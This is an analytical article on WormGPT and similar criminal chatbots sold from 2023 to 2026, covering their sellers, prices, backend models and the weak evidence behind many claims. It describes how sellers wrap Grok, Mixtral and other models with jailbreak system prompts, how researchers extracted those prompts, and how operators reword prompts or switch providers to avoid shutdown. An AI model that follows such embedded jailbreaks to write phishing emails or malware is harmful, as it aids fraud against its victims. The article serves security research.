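# WormGPT and the criminal market for uncensored AI chatbots

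## The original WormGPT, 2023

WormGPT was a chatbot that a seller calling himself "Last" offered on Hack Forums, an English-language hacking forum, in the summer of 2023. It did much the same things as ChatGPT, and Last advertised that it would also do what ChatGPT refused to do, such as write fraudulent emails and malicious code. He closed it after about six weeks, but unrelated sellers have used the name since.

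Chatbots of this kind run on a large language model (LLM), a program that learns from an enormous amount of text which words are likely to follow which, and so can write text or code on request. *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024), an Indiana University study of chatbots sold for crime, describes two ways to use a ready-made model for a particular purpose. A developer can leave the model as it is and steer it with written instructions, which costs almost nothing. Or the developer can fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of examples chosen for the job, which takes suitable data and a lot of computing power. Much of the argument over what WormGPT was is about whether anyone fine-tuned a model for it.

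OpenAI built ChatGPT to refuse some requests. It trained its models on people's ratings of their answers, had testers try to provoke bad ones, and runs a separate filter that checks text for prohibited content. These measures are called guardrails, and a jailbreak is wording that gets a request past them. *Hype vs. Reality*, a report by Sancho and Ciancaglini for the security firm Trend Micro, found that most criminal talk about AI in 2023 was about either jailbreaks for ChatGPT or criminal alternatives to it, so a chatbot that needed no jailbreak had an obvious market.

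Phishing means sending messages that falsely appear to come from someone the recipient trusts, to get a password, a payment or a click on a harmful link. Business email compromise (BEC) is the version aimed at companies. DomainTools' *161. The Early Bird Gets the WormGPT* (2023) describes a fraudster who poses as a trusted figure, probably a colleague, and gets the victim to send money or company secrets. A BEC email may carry no malicious attachment or link and depend on its wording instead. Poor English used to give many of these emails away, and Warminsky notes in *By criminals, for criminals* that an attacker who isn't fluent in the victim's language may want help polishing the text.

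Criminals could also get that help from legitimate chatbots. In one forum post from the time, a user recommended writing the email in one's own language, translating it, and then having ChatGPT make it more formal. A polite request to pay an invoice looks like ordinary business correspondence, so guardrails have little reason to block it.

### From announcement to closure

Last announced in March 2023 that he was developing WormGPT. According to Sancho and Ciancaglini, he promised fast and stable replies, no limit on length, no censorship and a strong focus on privacy. *Dark AI tools*, by the security firm Outpost24, dates the launch on Hack Forums to 28 June. The launch post said the tool "lets you do all sorts of illegal stuff". On 14 July an account with the near-identical name "Laste" advertised the service on Exploit, a Russian-language forum whose members were more serious criminals,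 and claimed to have been working on it since February.

Few people outside the forums had heard of WormGPT until 13 July, when the security company SlashNext published a report by Daniel Kelley, a reformed hacker. Security Boulevard's *WormGPT* is a syndicated copy of the report. SlashNext had gained access to the tool and described one experiment, in which researchers asked it for an email pressing an account manager to pay a fraudulent invoice. Kelley called the result "remarkably persuasive" and "strategically cunning", and concluded that such tools were a significant threat even in the hands of novices.

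The evidence behind that conclusion is one email and one reader's opinion of it. SlashNext did not report sending the email to anyone. It did not compare the email with one written by a human fraudster or by ChatGPT, and no novice took part. Lin and colleagues later ran proper tests on nine services, but not on WormGPT. SlashNext also sold email security, and its post ends by inviting readers to try its product against BEC. Kelley may well have been right about the email, but the most repeated finding about WormGPT is not based on any measurement.

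Press coverage went beyond SlashNext's findings. SiliconANGLE's *Cybercriminals are using custom ‘WormGPT’ for business email compromise attacks* (2023), published the same day, said hackers were using WormGPT to write persuasive emails, "significantly increasing the success rate of such attacks", although SlashNext had not measured a success rate. The article also dated WormGPT's development to 2021, but that is the year its underlying model was released. SOCRadar's *WormGPT* (2026) counted more than a hundred outlets that covered the story.

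On 15 July 2023, Last told a forum user that his developer was thinking of buying the project. The next day, someone called "darkstux" opened a second Telegram channel with its own website and prices. Last announced on 21 July that he had no website and that anyone offering WormGPT outside his two forum threads was a reseller or a scammer. Outpost24 considers it a realistic possibility that he had sold the project to darkstux. Both channels closed on the same day in August, which Outpost24 takes as apparent confirmation that the two were connected. Also on 21 July, a customer posted the address of the interface that handled the tool's requests. The interface required no password, so anyone with the address could use WormGPT for free.

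On 8 August the journalist Brian Krebs identified Last, the seller, as Rafael Morais, a 23-year-old programmer from Porto, Portugal. Hack Forums lets members look up a user's earlier nicknames, and Last's first one led Krebs to a TikTok account, then to an Instagram account, and then to Morais. In an interview with Krebs on Security (2023), Morais said that about 200 customers had paid so far, that other coders had done roughly two thirds of the work, and that he wasn't in it for the money. Nobody has confirmed the customer figure.

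He also said that WormGPT was acquiring guardrails. By his account, it already refused to discuss murder, drug trafficking, kidnapping, child abuse material, ransomware and financial crime. He said in August that he was also working on blocking BEC, the use SlashNext had publicised in July, and that WormGPT's BEC output was already mostly incomplete. In late July, he was still telling a forum member he was 99 percent sure that malware from WormGPT would get past most antivirus programs. Krebs on Security reports no test of that claim.

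Morais told Krebs that anyone who tried WormGPT could see that it had "no difference from any other uncensored AI or even chatgpt with jailbreaks". This went against his interest as a seller, which is a reason to take it seriously, but he may have been playing the product down because a reporter had just found out who he was.

Last shut down the service the same day, according to Sancho and Ciancaglini; Outpost24 dates the announcement to 9 August. He blamed media attention. Outpost24 notes that the decision came just after a journalist had published his name, but doesn't say whether the two were connected.

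### GPT-J and the training data nobody saw

Morais told Krebs that WormGPT had run on GPT-J 6B since its launch. EleutherAI, a group that develops open models, released GPT-J in 2021. The model has six billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, while the largest models at the time had hundreds of billions. Its weights are open, so anyone can download, run and alter it without a company controlling its answers. By this account, Last did not have to break any guardrails to build WormGPT. In his farewell post, he described GPT-J itself as uncensored.

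The creator claimed to have fine-tuned the model. Relying on his word, SOCRadar lists the training material as malware code, write-ups of software vulnerabilities and phishing templates. When a prospective buyer asked about the training data in a July 2023 forum thread, the creator answered that it came from several sources with a focus on malware.

Fine-tuning of that sort would roughly involve feeding the model malicious scripts and fraudulent emails, having it predict each next piece of text, and adjusting its parameters slightly whenever the prediction was wrong. After enough examples, the model would adopt that style more readily and reproduce its common patterns with less prompting. The training would not add to the model's six billion parameters or give it a way to run its code and check that it works. So even a genuine malware dataset might have made WormGPT more likely to produce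 malicious code, and in a more idiomatic style, without making it good at programming.

Last never showed the dataset, so it is unclear whether it existed. SlashNext, which had access to the tool, wrote only that WormGPT was "allegedly" trained on such data and that the author kept the details confidential. Sancho and Ciancaglini didn't know what Last had used either, but they judged WormGPT to be most likely the only real custom model mentioned on Hack Forums. They suspected that its rivals there were jailbroken ChatGPT under another name. Lin and colleagues group WormGPT with the fine-tuned services when they discuss prices, but their table of services leaves its technical basis blank.

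Last's own statements don't settle it. He told Krebs that the "game changer" was the size of the dataset, in the same breath as saying that the product was no different from other uncensored AI. His farewell post went further: WormGPT was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT", and anyone could get similar results from GPT-J. If that was true, the special training had achieved very little, or had never happened. Putting the same requests to WormGPT and to plain GPT-J would have been an easy way to find out. SlashNext was in a position to try it and reported no such comparison.­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­

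Sancho and Ciancaglini may be right that WormGPT was a custom model, but nobody has demonstrated any improvement over GPT-J.

### Prices, payments and buyers who got nothing

Published prices for WormGPT differ. Krebs on Security gives 500 to 5,000 euros per licence. *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral* (Simonovich, 2025), written for the security firm Cato Networks, gives 60 to 100 euros a month, 550 euros a year and about 5,000 euros for a private setup. The two accounts are consistent if Krebs's range runs from the yearly licence to the private setup and excludes the monthly rate. The monthly rate probably rose, since Tom's Hardware's *WormGPT Might Become Hackers' New Best Imaginary Friend* reported 60 euros in July, while Outpost24 lists 100. Darkstux charged $90 a month or $850 a year. Lin and colleagues recorded 109 euros a month, which matches neither seller's prices.

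Lin and colleagues also estimated the service's revenue from two cryptocurrency addresses that they attributed to WormGPT, one for bitcoin and one for ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. Between 20 July and 12 September 2023, the bitcoin address received 27 payments and the ether address received 57. They put the revenue at $28,325, with $26,783 from 0.24141306 bitcoin and $1,542 from 2.4115588 ether, and called the sum "staggering".

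The study's sum is wrong because its dollar conversions don't match 2023 prices. It values 0.2414 BTC at $26,783, which implies a price of about $111,000 per bitcoin, but StatMuse's *bitcoin price monthly 2023* shows a peak of $31,815 for July to September. The ether figure is too low. It implies about $640 per coin, while *Ethereum Price in 2023* lists $1,872 on 1 August and $1,628 on 1 September.

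Both dollar figures do, however, look like the price of one whole coin. Forkast had bitcoin at $26,745 on 13 October 2023, the day after Lin and colleagues finished collecting forum listings, and ether had just touched a low of $1,524. The likeliest explanation is that someone copied down the price of a coin and forgot to multiply it by the number of coins. Doing the multiplication gives:

| Price of one BTC and one ETH | 0.2414 BTC | 2.4116 ETH | Total |
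|---|---|---|---|
| The study's dollar figures ($26,783 and $1,542) | $6,466 | $3,719 | about $10,200 |
| 1 August 2023 ($29,231 and $1,872) | $7,057 | $4,514 | about $11,600 |
| 1 September 2023 ($25,934 and $1,628) | $6,261 | $3,927 | about $10,200 |

So the addresses took in somewhat over $10,000, a little more than a third of the published figure. The payment sizes also support the corrected figures. At $1,542 for 57 payments, the average ether customer would have paid $27, less than half the lowest monthly price recorded. The corrected average is $65 to $80, which is at least near the July price of 60 euros.

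It is also unclear whether all the payments went to Last. They continued for five weeks after Last closed the service, and Lin and colleagues don't say how many of the 84 arrived then. They checked that the amounts matched WormGPT's prices, but an impostor could have charged the same prices. The trace therefore can't confirm or refute the claim of 200 customers, some of whom would have paid before 20 July anyway.

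The researchers tried to buy WormGPT from a website that promised to email access automatically once a cryptocurrency payment had cleared. They paid but received nothing. They may well have paid a reseller or a fraudster, since Last had said in July that he had no website, and their reference list gives the shop's title as "Wormgpt v4 is here!" The shop was still online in June 2024, ten months after the closure.

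Lin and colleagues found several other buyers on underground forums who had paid for WormGPT and received nothing. Sophos' *Cybercriminals can’t agree on GPTs* quotes users of Hack Forums and of XSS, a Russian-language forum, who called the project a scam. It was not entirely a scam, since SlashNext did get answers from WormGPT. But the customers whom Last did supply also got little for their money. One complained on Hack Forums that his licence had stopped working, and Outpost24 found posts suggesting that others had bought access for a year or for life.

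## The versions built on Grok and Mixtral

On 17 June 2025, Simonovich described two newer chatbots sold under the name WormGPT. A user called "xzin0vich" advertised the first on BreachForums, another hacking forum, on 26 October 2024, and one called "keanu" advertised the second there on 25 February 2025. Buyers accessed both chatbots through Telegram, a messaging app that supports automated accounts, or bots. Simonovich concluded that xzin0vich's bot ran on Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral AI, and that keanu's ran on Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI.

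Xzin0vich's Telegram channel had about 7,500 members, but they weren't necessarily customers, and Simonovich gives no sales figures or price for either bot. The prices quoted in CyberScoop's *Researchers say AI hacking tools sold online were powered by Grok, Mixtral* and The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* are the ones Simonovich lists for the original 2023 WormGPT. In an advertisement described by CyberScoop, xzin0vich offered help with "cyber security and hacking issues" and disclaimed legal responsibility for anything buyers did with the bot.

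### How a wrapper works

Simonovich called keanu's bot a wrapper, meaning a service that passes users' messages to a model someone else made. The buyer types a request to the Telegram bot, and Telegram delivers it to the operator's server. The server adds a system prompt, which is hidden instructions on how the model should behave, and sends everything to the backend model. The model's reply goes back to the server, and the bot posts it under the name WormGPT. The model doesn't retain earlier requests, so the server resends the system prompt and the conversation so far with every new message.

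If a company runs the backend model, the operator pays for access through the company's application programming interface (API), and each request includes a key that identifies his account. Mixtral, like GPT-J, is an open-weight model, so an operator can also run it on his own computer without a key. Either way, he needs only a short program and some written instructions, and he doesn't have to train a model.

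The seller writes the jailbreak into the system prompt once, so the buyer can ask for a phishing email in plain words. Developers add guardrails to commercial models but also train them to follow the instructions of the businesses that use them, and the jailbreak is meant to make the model follow those instructions despite the guardrails. Simonovich told The Record that the two bots did not depend on vulnerabilities in Grok or Mixtral. Nobody broke into anything, but if he was right about keanu's bot, Grok's guardrails still failed.

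### What Cato got the bots to reveal

Simonovich got access to both bots and first asked each one who it was. He then asked for a phishing email and a script to collect passwords and other credentials from a Windows 11 computer, and each bot produced both. He doesn't report running the scripts, so the test showed that the bots would answer such requests but not how good the answers were.

He then used his own jailbreaks to try to find out which models the bots ran on. The reply from Keanu's bot named Grok. A few days later he obtained the bot's system prompt, and a few days after that, a different one with new instructions not to reveal it.

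A model's answer to this question is weak evidence, because a model can't inspect itself to check. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, explain that a model can't reliably identify itself unless its developer trains it to. Without that training, its answer is based on the text it learned from, which may mention other companies' models far more often than its own. Seven of the 27 models they tested misreported their identity. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask*, found that 11 of 41 commercial models named the wrong developer, and six of those never named the right one however the researchers asked.

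However, the pattern of mistakes favours Simonovich's conclusion. In Zheng and colleagues' study, models that named the wrong developer most often named OpenAI, and none named xAI. In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) asked 16 models questions designed to cause slips. Depending on the model, the share of conversations with a plainly false identity claim ranged from 0 to 82 percent, and most of the false claims named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. So it would have meant very little if keanu's bot had said it was ChatGPT, but few models say they are Grok by accident. These studies mostly tested later models than those available to keanu, so the comparison is rough.

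Grok's name could also have been planted deliberately, since an operator can write any name into the system prompt and the bot will probably repeat it. But keanu had no obvious reason to do this, because a customer who learned the name might wonder why he was paying a middleman. CyberScoop adds that the name appeared when Simonovich got the bot to show the beginning of the text it was processing. If so, it may have come from keanu's own instructions, which would be better evidence than the model's description of itself.

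ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime*, published in August 2026, examined Kriminal, a later Grok wrapper whose bot identified itself as Grok 4. The website's code listed xAI as the main supplier but named Grok 3 models, so the bot apparently named the right company but the wrong version, unless the list was out of date. ThreatDown called such self-reports "suggestive, not evidence" and relied on the code.

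### Leaked prompts and the case for Mixtral

A leaked system prompt is better evidence of which model a chatbot runs on than the model's own answer. The prompt is part of the model's input, so the model can copy it, and the person who wrote it usually knows which model he is using. Prompt extraction can also be tested on bots whose prompts are public. Lin and colleagues tried it on 143 such bots and succeeded with 93 percent. When Zheng and colleagues recovered the prompt of Grok 4.1 Fast, it scored 0.89 out of 1 for similarity in meaning to the version xAI had published. But only 2 percent of the prompts they recovered matched the original word for word, and most were vague paraphrases.

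Keanu's bot may have given two different prompts because keanu rewrote his instructions, as Simonovich believed, or because the model was improvising. The added instructions against disclosure make a rewrite more likely. Every message passed through keanu's server, so he could have seen someone extracting the first version.

Xzin0vich's prompt contained the line "WormGPT should not answer the standard Mixtral model", presumably with an "as" missing, which suggests that the bot ran on Mixtral. Simonovich considered whether the line was left over from an earlier version or planted to mislead, but rejected both explanations because the bot also gave technical details of Mixtral. It reported that the model used two experts (alternative sub-networks) for each token (a word or part of one) and had eight key-value heads, which are part of the mechanism that lets a model refer back to earlier text.

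TechRepublic's *Two WormGPT Clones That Use Grok and Mixtral Found in Underground Forum* (2025) treated these details as confirmation, but they add little evidence. A model can't look up its own settings or name. It can only repeat information from its training data or prompt, and Mistral had published both numbers, so another model could have learned them. Grok-1, which xAI released openly in March 2024, also uses two experts per token and eight key-value heads. Simonovich had "high confidence" that the model was Mixtral, and he was probably right, but almost all the evidence comes from one sentence in the prompt.

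Simonovich also wrote that xzin0vich had "likely" fine-tuned the model on criminal material. This is a guess, because a system prompt alone could explain the bot's name and why it would write malware. Like SlashNext in 2023, he reports no comparison with the plain model.

If keanu was a paying customer, xAI could have searched its records for his prompt. Neither xAI nor Mistral answered The Record's repeated requests for comment, and neither replied to CyberScoop before publication.

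### Better ways to identify a model

Lin and colleagues had stronger evidence for most of the services they obtained in 2023. Two of them, WolfGPT and Evil-GPT, came as source code that specified which OpenAI models they called. XXXGPT had a demonstration version on Poe, a public site for hosting chatbots, where its page listed the model. For services with their own websites, the researchers watched the traffic between their browser and the server. EscapeGPT's traffic included the labels "model=gpt-3.5-turbo" and "jailbreak=gpt-evil".

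None of this would have worked on the bots Simonovich tested. A Telegram user's phone exchanges messages only with Telegram, and the operator's server sends the request to the backend model, so the user can't see it.

To identify the models behind DarkGPT, EscapeGPT and FreedomGPT from their answers, Lin and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise which model had written a text. They gave each of six candidate models 20 requests for malicious code. They repeated every request six times at each of 21 settings for how much the answers vary, and collected 15,114 responses. The classifier turned each response into numbers, treating prose and code separately, and learned which patterns went with which model.

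In testing, the classifier reached a precision and recall of 0.87, meaning it was right about 87 percent of the time when it named a model and recognised about 87 percent of each model's responses. It attributed DarkGPT to OpenAI's Davinci-003, EscapeGPT to GPT-3.5, and FreedomGPT to Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored, an open-weight model. All three attributions matched evidence from the services' own pages or traffic.

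The classifier has to choose one of its six candidate models. Neither Grok nor Mixtral was among them, so it would have misidentified both of the bots on BreachForums. But GPT-J was a candidate, so the classifier could have tested Last's account of the original WormGPT if the researchers had received the access they paid for.

### Who can shut them down

How a seller built a service largely determines who can stop it:

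| What is behind the service | Examples | Who can cut it off |
|---|---|---|
| A commercial model with a jailbreak | keanu's WormGPT, EscapeGPT, XXXGPT | The company that runs the model |
| A commercial model with few guardrails | WolfGPT, Evil-GPT, DarkGPT | The company that runs the model |
| An uncensored open-weight model | FreedomGPT | Whoever hosts the service |
| A model the seller fine-tuned | The original WormGPT, if Last was telling the truth | Whoever hosts the trained copy |
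| Nothing | Shops that took payment and sent no access | The shop's web host and payment processor |

Jailbroken commercial models seem easiest to stop, because the operator sends his instructions to the developer with every request. Simonovich told The Record that xAI could in theory recognise the prompts and revoke the keys, but that this could become "a cat-and-mouse game". An operator can reword the prompt, as keanu apparently did within days, open another account, or switch to another company's model. Mascellino (2026), in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*, reported on a commercial hacking tool that used Anthropic's models in the same way.

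Kriminal rents models from several companies at once. ThreatDown found Grok, Mistral and Llama models in Kriminal's code, and an option labelled as Anthropic's Claude. It argued that the service was resilient because each supplier sees only its own part. That seems overstated, since the same code described Grok as the main engine for all chats. Losing xAI would have broken most of the service until its operators found a replacement. SiliconANGLE's *Criminal AI tool Kriminal is mostly just Grok with a jailbreak* (2026) notes that Grok's terms forbid jailbreaking and the resale of its output. SiliconANGLE found no public information on whether the companies behind the models had acted.

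OpenAI once shut down three of these services, apparently without meaning to. On 4 January 2024 it retired Davinci-002 and Davinci-003, older models offered through its API. Lin and colleagues report that this ended WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT. The source code of WolfGPT and Evil-GPT contained no jailbreak, because the old models would write malicious code without one. The sellers advertised freedom from censorship but depended on OpenAI like any legitimate customer. They could presumably have switched to another model, yet all three services were still unavailable in March 2024.

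Nobody can retire an open-weight model in this way. FreedomGPT was still running that March, and if xzin0vich ran Mixtral on his own server, Mistral couldn't switch it off. If he rented it through Mistral's API, the company could have closed his account. Simonovich doesn't say which he did, so we can't tell from the model's name alone who could have stopped the bot. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) reports on Luciferus, another uncensored service, which probably also uses an open-weight model. Sellers have many models to choose from. SiliconANGLE cites a ThreatDown count of 6,644 models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, that their uploaders had labelled "uncensored" or something similar. If the site deleted them all, copies already downloaded would still work.

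Fine-tuning makes little difference to this. A seller can keep his own fine-tuned copy of an open-weight model wherever he likes, but if he fine-tunes a model on a company's servers, he can lose it along with his account.

Hosts can take these services down, but they don't always do so. Besides the paid services, Lin and colleagues found 198 free malicious chatbots on Poe and a similar site, FlowGPT, and reported them to both in late 2023. By March 2024, 70 percent of those on Poe and 86 percent of those on FlowGPT were still available. The researchers also paid for FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT and, as with WormGPT, received nothing. A model developer can do nothing about a shop like that, which may have no chatbot to shut down. BLACKHATGPT's shop used Netlify, an ordinary web host, and was still open in June 2024.

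## WormGPT 4 and its rivals in 2025 and 2026

Around 27 September 2025, sellers began advertising another WormGPT on Telegram and forums such as DarknetArmy. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published an analysis of it that November. The sellers called the product WormGPT on their website but WormGPT 4 on Telegram, and Unit 42 used the longer name to distinguish it from other sites that claim to be WormGPT.

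A subscription cost $50 a month, $110 for three months or $175 a year. For $220, a buyer got lifetime access and the full source code. That was less than the price of five months at the monthly rate, an odd price for a seller who expects to stay in business. If the seller rents the model from a company and pays for every request, he will eventually lose money on a lifetime customer who keeps using the service. Buyers also had reason to doubt that lifetime access would last, because the original WormGPT had closed so quickly.

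The sellers kept their model secret and wouldn't say whether they were jailbreaking someone else's. Unit 42 described WormGPT 4 as a purpose-built model and an advance on simple jailbroken ones. That may be true, but its analysis doesn't rule out a wrapper like keanu's. The source code might have settled the question, as it did for WolfGPT and Evil-GPT, but Unit 42 doesn't report buying it.

We also don't know how many customers there were. The Telegram channel had 571 subscribers, whom Unit 42 called a dedicated and active user base, but like xzin0vich's followers, they weren't necessarily customers.

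### What Unit 42 got from WormGPT 4

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand money for the key. Unit 42 asked WormGPT 4 for a script to encrypt all the PDF files on a Windows computer, and received one in PowerShell, a scripting language that comes with Windows. The user could change the file type and the folders to search. The script used AES-256, a standard encryption method, and included an option to send stolen data through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. WormGPT 4 also wrote a ransom note with a 72-hour deadline, after which the price would double.

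Unit 42 calls the script "functional" in its text and "rudimentary" in a caption. Both could be right, since a crude script can still encrypt files. But Unit 42 doesn't report running the script, so it apparently called it functional because the code looked right to people who know PowerShell. The chatbot also described the script as fully functional, but that isn't evidence that it works.

Unit 42 also doesn't report testing the script against antivirus software or comparing WormGPT 4 with a mainstream model. A comparison would have been useful because encrypting files is an ordinary programming task, and a mainstream chatbot might have written much of the same script for someone who didn't mention ransom. The test does show that WormGPT 4 will answer an openly criminal request.

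There is even less evidence about WormGPT 4's emails. Unit 42 wrote that the chatbot could convincingly imitate a chief executive or a supplier, but the only phishing email in the analysis comes from a different chatbot, KawaiiGPT.

TechRadar's *Malicious LLMs are letting even unskilled hackers to craft dangerous new malware* described the script as "fully functioning encryptor malware" and added that criminals were apparently using both chatbots in attacks. The second claim comes from Unit 42, which concluded that its analysis "confirms" active use by attackers. Unit 42's evidence consists of advertisements, subscriber counts and its own requests to the chatbots, and it describes no attack that used either chatbot.

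SOCRadar got less impressive results from a WormGPT-branded chatbot that it bought with cryptocurrency and wrote about in April 2026. It doesn't name the site, so this may not have been WormGPT 4. A human operator with poor English handled the payment, and access came through a Telegram bot within an hour. The bot wrote a keylogger (a program that records what someone types), a fake Google sign-in page and ransomware to encrypt the files on a Windows desktop. SOCRadar said the keylogger was easy to find online and called the ransomware a decent attempt that "hardly" worked. It doesn't explain how it tested the code.

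### KawaiiGPT, the free alternative

KawaiiGPT is a free chatbot that Unit 42 first identified in July 2025 on the code-sharing site GitHub. Unit 42 needed less than five minutes to set it up on most versions of Linux. *Kawaii* is Japanese for "cute", and the chatbot often introduces its answers with baby talk and a smiley.

Unit 42 asked it for a phishing email from a fake bank, a ransom note and two Python scripts. One script was for moving from one Linux computer to another, which attackers do after breaking into a network. It logs in through SSH, the usual way to control a Linux computer remotely, and runs commands, roughly as a system administrator does every day. Unit 42 notes that the script authenticates as a legitimate user, so the attacker must already have a working login.

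The other script searches a Windows computer for saved emails and sends them to the attacker as attachments. Unit 42 called this method stealthy because it uses a standard part of Python, but didn't report testing whether security software would detect it. Unit 42 considered KawaiiGPT's code simpler than WormGPT 4's, and again didn't report running it.

KawaiiGPT's maker says it runs on a custom model. Unit 42 took no position on this claim, but it is probably false. A capable model takes up many gigabytes, which would be hard to download and start in five minutes on an ordinary computer. In an update, the maker reported running costs, more than 500 registered users and several hundred active each week. He could hardly have counted weekly users unless the program contacted a server. The same update mentioned work involving "Grok / Claude", two commercial models, but that alone doesn't show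 that KawaiiGPT used either.

The user numbers come from the maker himself. In early November 2025, his Telegram channel had 180 members, far fewer than he said had registered.

### The 19,000 leaked user records

On 10 February 2026, someone on BreachForums claimed to have published the user database of a public website that sells subscriptions under the WormGPT name. The database supposedly contained the email addresses, subscriptions and payment details of more than 19,000 users. SOCRadar reported this as an allegation in *Alleged Discord Exploit Sale & WormGPT Database Leak Detected* and noted that the poster had supplied a screenshot. By April, SOCRadar was writing that the leak had exposed over 19,000 users, without mentioning any new evidence.

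The news site Cybernews examined a sample of the data, and its headline presented the leak as the attackers' claim. Zimmermann reports in *Alleged WormGPT breach exposes 19,000 user records, researchers say* that Cybernews found the sample consistent with real user records and thought the poster credible enough that the claim was hard to dismiss. The WormGPT site's operators had not confirmed it. Rankiteo, a company that rates firms' security, summarised the same Cybernews report and called the data "verified by researchers", which is too strong. A realistic sample is good evidence that someone obtained some records, but it doesn't establish that there were 19,000 of them.

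It is also unclear whether this site and WormGPT 4 are the same business. Rankiteo's summary lists the leaked site's prices as $50 a month and $220 for life, exactly what WormGPT 4 charged. The two may be the same business, or someone writing about the leak may have assumed so and copied WormGPT 4's prices. By 1 December 2026, TrustMRR, where small software companies publish their revenue, listed the site at $99 per billing cycle or $199 for life. Sellers change their prices, so the difference doesn't rule out a connection. SOCRadar found no verifiable link between the site and the developer of the original WormGPT.

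Even if all 19,000 records are real, they may not represent 19,000 customers. People can register on a site like this out of curiosity, to write about it, or with someone else's email address. Botcrawl notes that a leaked address doesn't prove a person's identity or criminal intent. Some paying customers aren't criminals, as SOCRadar's purchase of a WormGPT subscription shows. Another version of the TrustMRR listing describes the site's audience as hackers, malware developers and red teamers, whom companies hire to test their systems by attacking them.

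TrustMRR, using data from the payment company Stripe, counted 41 active subscriptions on the site, or about 0.2 percent of 19,000 users. The true share of paying users was probably higher, because people who bought lifetime access wouldn't count as subscribers and others may have paid in cryptocurrency outside Stripe. The listing is also ten months newer than the leak. The full leaked file would give a better count, because Zimmermann says the sample included each user's plan and the amount paid, but Zimmermann, Rankiteo and SOCRadar don't give the number of paying customers.

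Customers of these services can also become victims. In August 2026, OSV's *MAL-2026-13466* (2026), an entry in a public database of unsafe software, listed nine versions of a package called "wormgpt-cli" as containing malicious code. Someone who installed it hoping to get WormGPT could have infected their own computer.

### Luciferus

On 24 August 2026 a user called "Optimus_Prime", who had joined in April, advertised Luciferus on Exploit, the Russian-language forum where Last had also advertised. Sophos' *Devil's advocate?* describes the service, and Markovic gives the details. On the forum, "Inquisitor" cost $35 a month, "Archdevil" $55 and "Prince of Darkness" $75, and buyers could also commission a private model trained on their own data. On the service's website, the plans were called Junior, Middle and Pro, and cost $22, $34.75 and $47.14. Sophos had no explanation for the difference.

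The seller of Luciferus claimed to have a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters, twenty times as many as GPT-J. Sophos couldn't verify this and assessed, with low confidence, that Luciferus was built on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Both could be partly true, since a seller who fine-tunes Qwen might call the result proprietary. But Sophos pointed out that training a new model takes a lot of expertise, data and computing power, and that many such services probably run on modified open models or custom system prompts.

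Sophos also suggested that Luciferus would be more stable than a jailbroken commercial model. That is correct if the seller runs Qwen himself, but Sophos had low confidence that the model was Qwen, so it can't have been very sure about the stability either.

Sophos tested Luciferus's cheapest plan by asking for a simple remote access trojan, a program that lets an attacker control someone else's computer. The chatbot supplied Python code and an explanation in Russian. Sophos did not run or check the code, and said only that the answer supported the seller's claim that the chatbot accepts such requests.

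### MessiahGPT and APEX AI

Trellix's *Weaponized AI* (2026) covers several services that the security firm found on criminal forums in the first half of 2026. MessiahGPT was the cheapest chatbot for which it gives a monthly price. Its seller, on BreachForums, offered 50 free queries without registration and plans from $8 a month, payable only in cryptocurrency. He listed ransomware, phishing kits and instructions for making explosives among its uses, but eSecurity Planet's *‘MessiahGPT’ AI Service Promises Ransomware, Phishing Kits, and Malware* reports that the public website advertised coding, security testing and research from public sources.

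The seller said he had trained MessiahGPT from scratch on leaked documents and unfiltered internet text, and that it had 128 experts, 16 of them active for each token. Trellix wrote that this was "not a jailbreak prompt applied to an existing commercial model", but said in the same passage that it couldn't verify the technical claims, so it couldn't rule out a jailbreak. The seller's comparison table doesn't help verify the claims, because it shows which requests other models refuse, not how good MessiahGPT's answers are.

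Sellers have made such claims before. Google found that Xanthorox, whose sellers also presented it as an independent model, relied on jailbroken commercial ones. SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026) notes that the operators of Kriminal, the Grok wrapper, sold it as an alternative to the mainstream industry. These cases don't prove that MessiahGPT's seller is lying, but training a capable model from scratch is expensive, and $8 a month is a low price for recovering that cost.

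Trellix reports no test of MessiahGPT. Cybersecurity Dive says that hackers cited by Accenture and Google Cloud had used it. If they did, their use is better evidence than the advertisement that criminals find it useful.

A user called "Shadowx007" advertised APEX AI on DarkForums as a tool for planning an entire attack. A buyer could supposedly enter a target's web address and receive a ranked plan for getting ransomware into its network, with the commands for each step. The program would search Shodan, which catalogues devices connected to the internet, and DeHashed, which holds leaked login details. Trellix headed its discussion of the tool "nation-state-grade attack planning service", although it couldn't tell whether APEX AI regularly produced plans as specific as the sample in the advertisement.

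The advertisement said that buyers would run APEX AI themselves, so Trellix concluded that no AI company could see their requests or close their accounts. This is true only if the model also runs on the buyer's computer, rather than the program passing requests to an AI company's model.

A possibly related tool with almost the same name costs $100 a month on Exploit. Sophos' *AI in the underground* says that the tool's seller, "ApexDev", introduced it on 12 April 2026, and that forum arbitrators had handled complaints about him, all of which were apparently resolved. Sophos did not validate his claims. ApexDev also released a program that exploits a known flaw in WinRAR, a file-compression tool, and said that his AI had written it. Trellix shows a record of the program from VirusTotal, a service that analyses suspicious files. The record is evidence that the program exists, but it can't show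 who or what wrote it, and ApexDev kept the source code to himself.

ApexDev told buyers that his tool was ordinary AI with "no magic", that it could produce small scripts in one go, and that serious work would still take skill. Jambul Tologonov of Trellix made a stronger claim, telling Cybersecurity Dive that a beginner could use a tool like APEX AI to carry out a sophisticated attack with a single prompt. They may have been talking about different products, but a seller has little reason to understate what his product can do, and Trellix reports no test that would support Tologonov's claim.

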